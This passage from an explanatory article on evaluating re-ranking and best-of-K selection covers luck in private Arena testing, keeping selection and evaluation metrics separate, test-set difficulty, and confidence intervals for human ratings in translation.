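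| True spread of the variants | Sampling error in each score | Apparent gain from the best of 20 | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 10 points | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| 10 points | 25 points | 50 | 7 | 43 |

Choosing a variant that people really like better is arguably ordinary product development, even if the testing is private. Votes cast after publication also correct for luck in the chosen variant's private score. If the site pools 3,000 private votes with 27,000 later ones, only a tenth of the boost from luck remains, and if it discards the private votes, none does.

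Even with fresh votes, the real gain is in what Arena voters reward, so if they favour long or confident answers, the company has selected for those too. A company that tested 20 variants still has an advantage over one that submitted a single model of equal average quality. Publishing the number of variants tested would let readers take this into account.

### What to report

A sound evaluation of re-ranking includes human judgements of the same model's greedy output and of the outputs chosen at several values of K, including K = 1. Tan and Monz chose K = 512 for Kaze-MT because earlier work had found automatic scores nearly as high there as at K = 1,024. Human raters saw only the outputs at K = 512, so Kaze-MT's place in the contest doesn't show whether 16 candidates would have done as well, or whether selection helped at all. The published evaluation should also state how the researchers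 chose K and confirm that they measured the final result on different inputs.

Readers also need a list of every metric used to filter the training data, compute rewards or select outputs. The evaluation metric should be of a different kind from these. For example, a language-model judge from another family could evaluate a system that selects outputs with CometKiwi. If the selection and evaluation metrics disagree, the report should show examples.

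The difficulty of the test set matters too. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) found that a strong system made few errors on WMT's 2024 test set for widely used languages. It argues that differences in XCOMET scores on that set depend more on which words the metric scores higher than on real mistakes. Re-ranking could raise the score on such a set just by choosing those words.

The human ratings should be blind, with one person rating all the versions of an input, as in the procedure for choosing K. If a second person also rates each output, the report can include how well the raters agree. Results should include a confidence interval for the difference between methods and, for translation, separate figures for accuracy and fluency, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other when the two are averaged.

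The interval will often be wide. In WMT's 2025 contest, most ESA scores for a system came from about 200 segments. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 20 points across segments, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.8 points. An evaluator with 200 segments can still rule out a large loss, if the report gives the interval and doesn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that the two methods are equally good.
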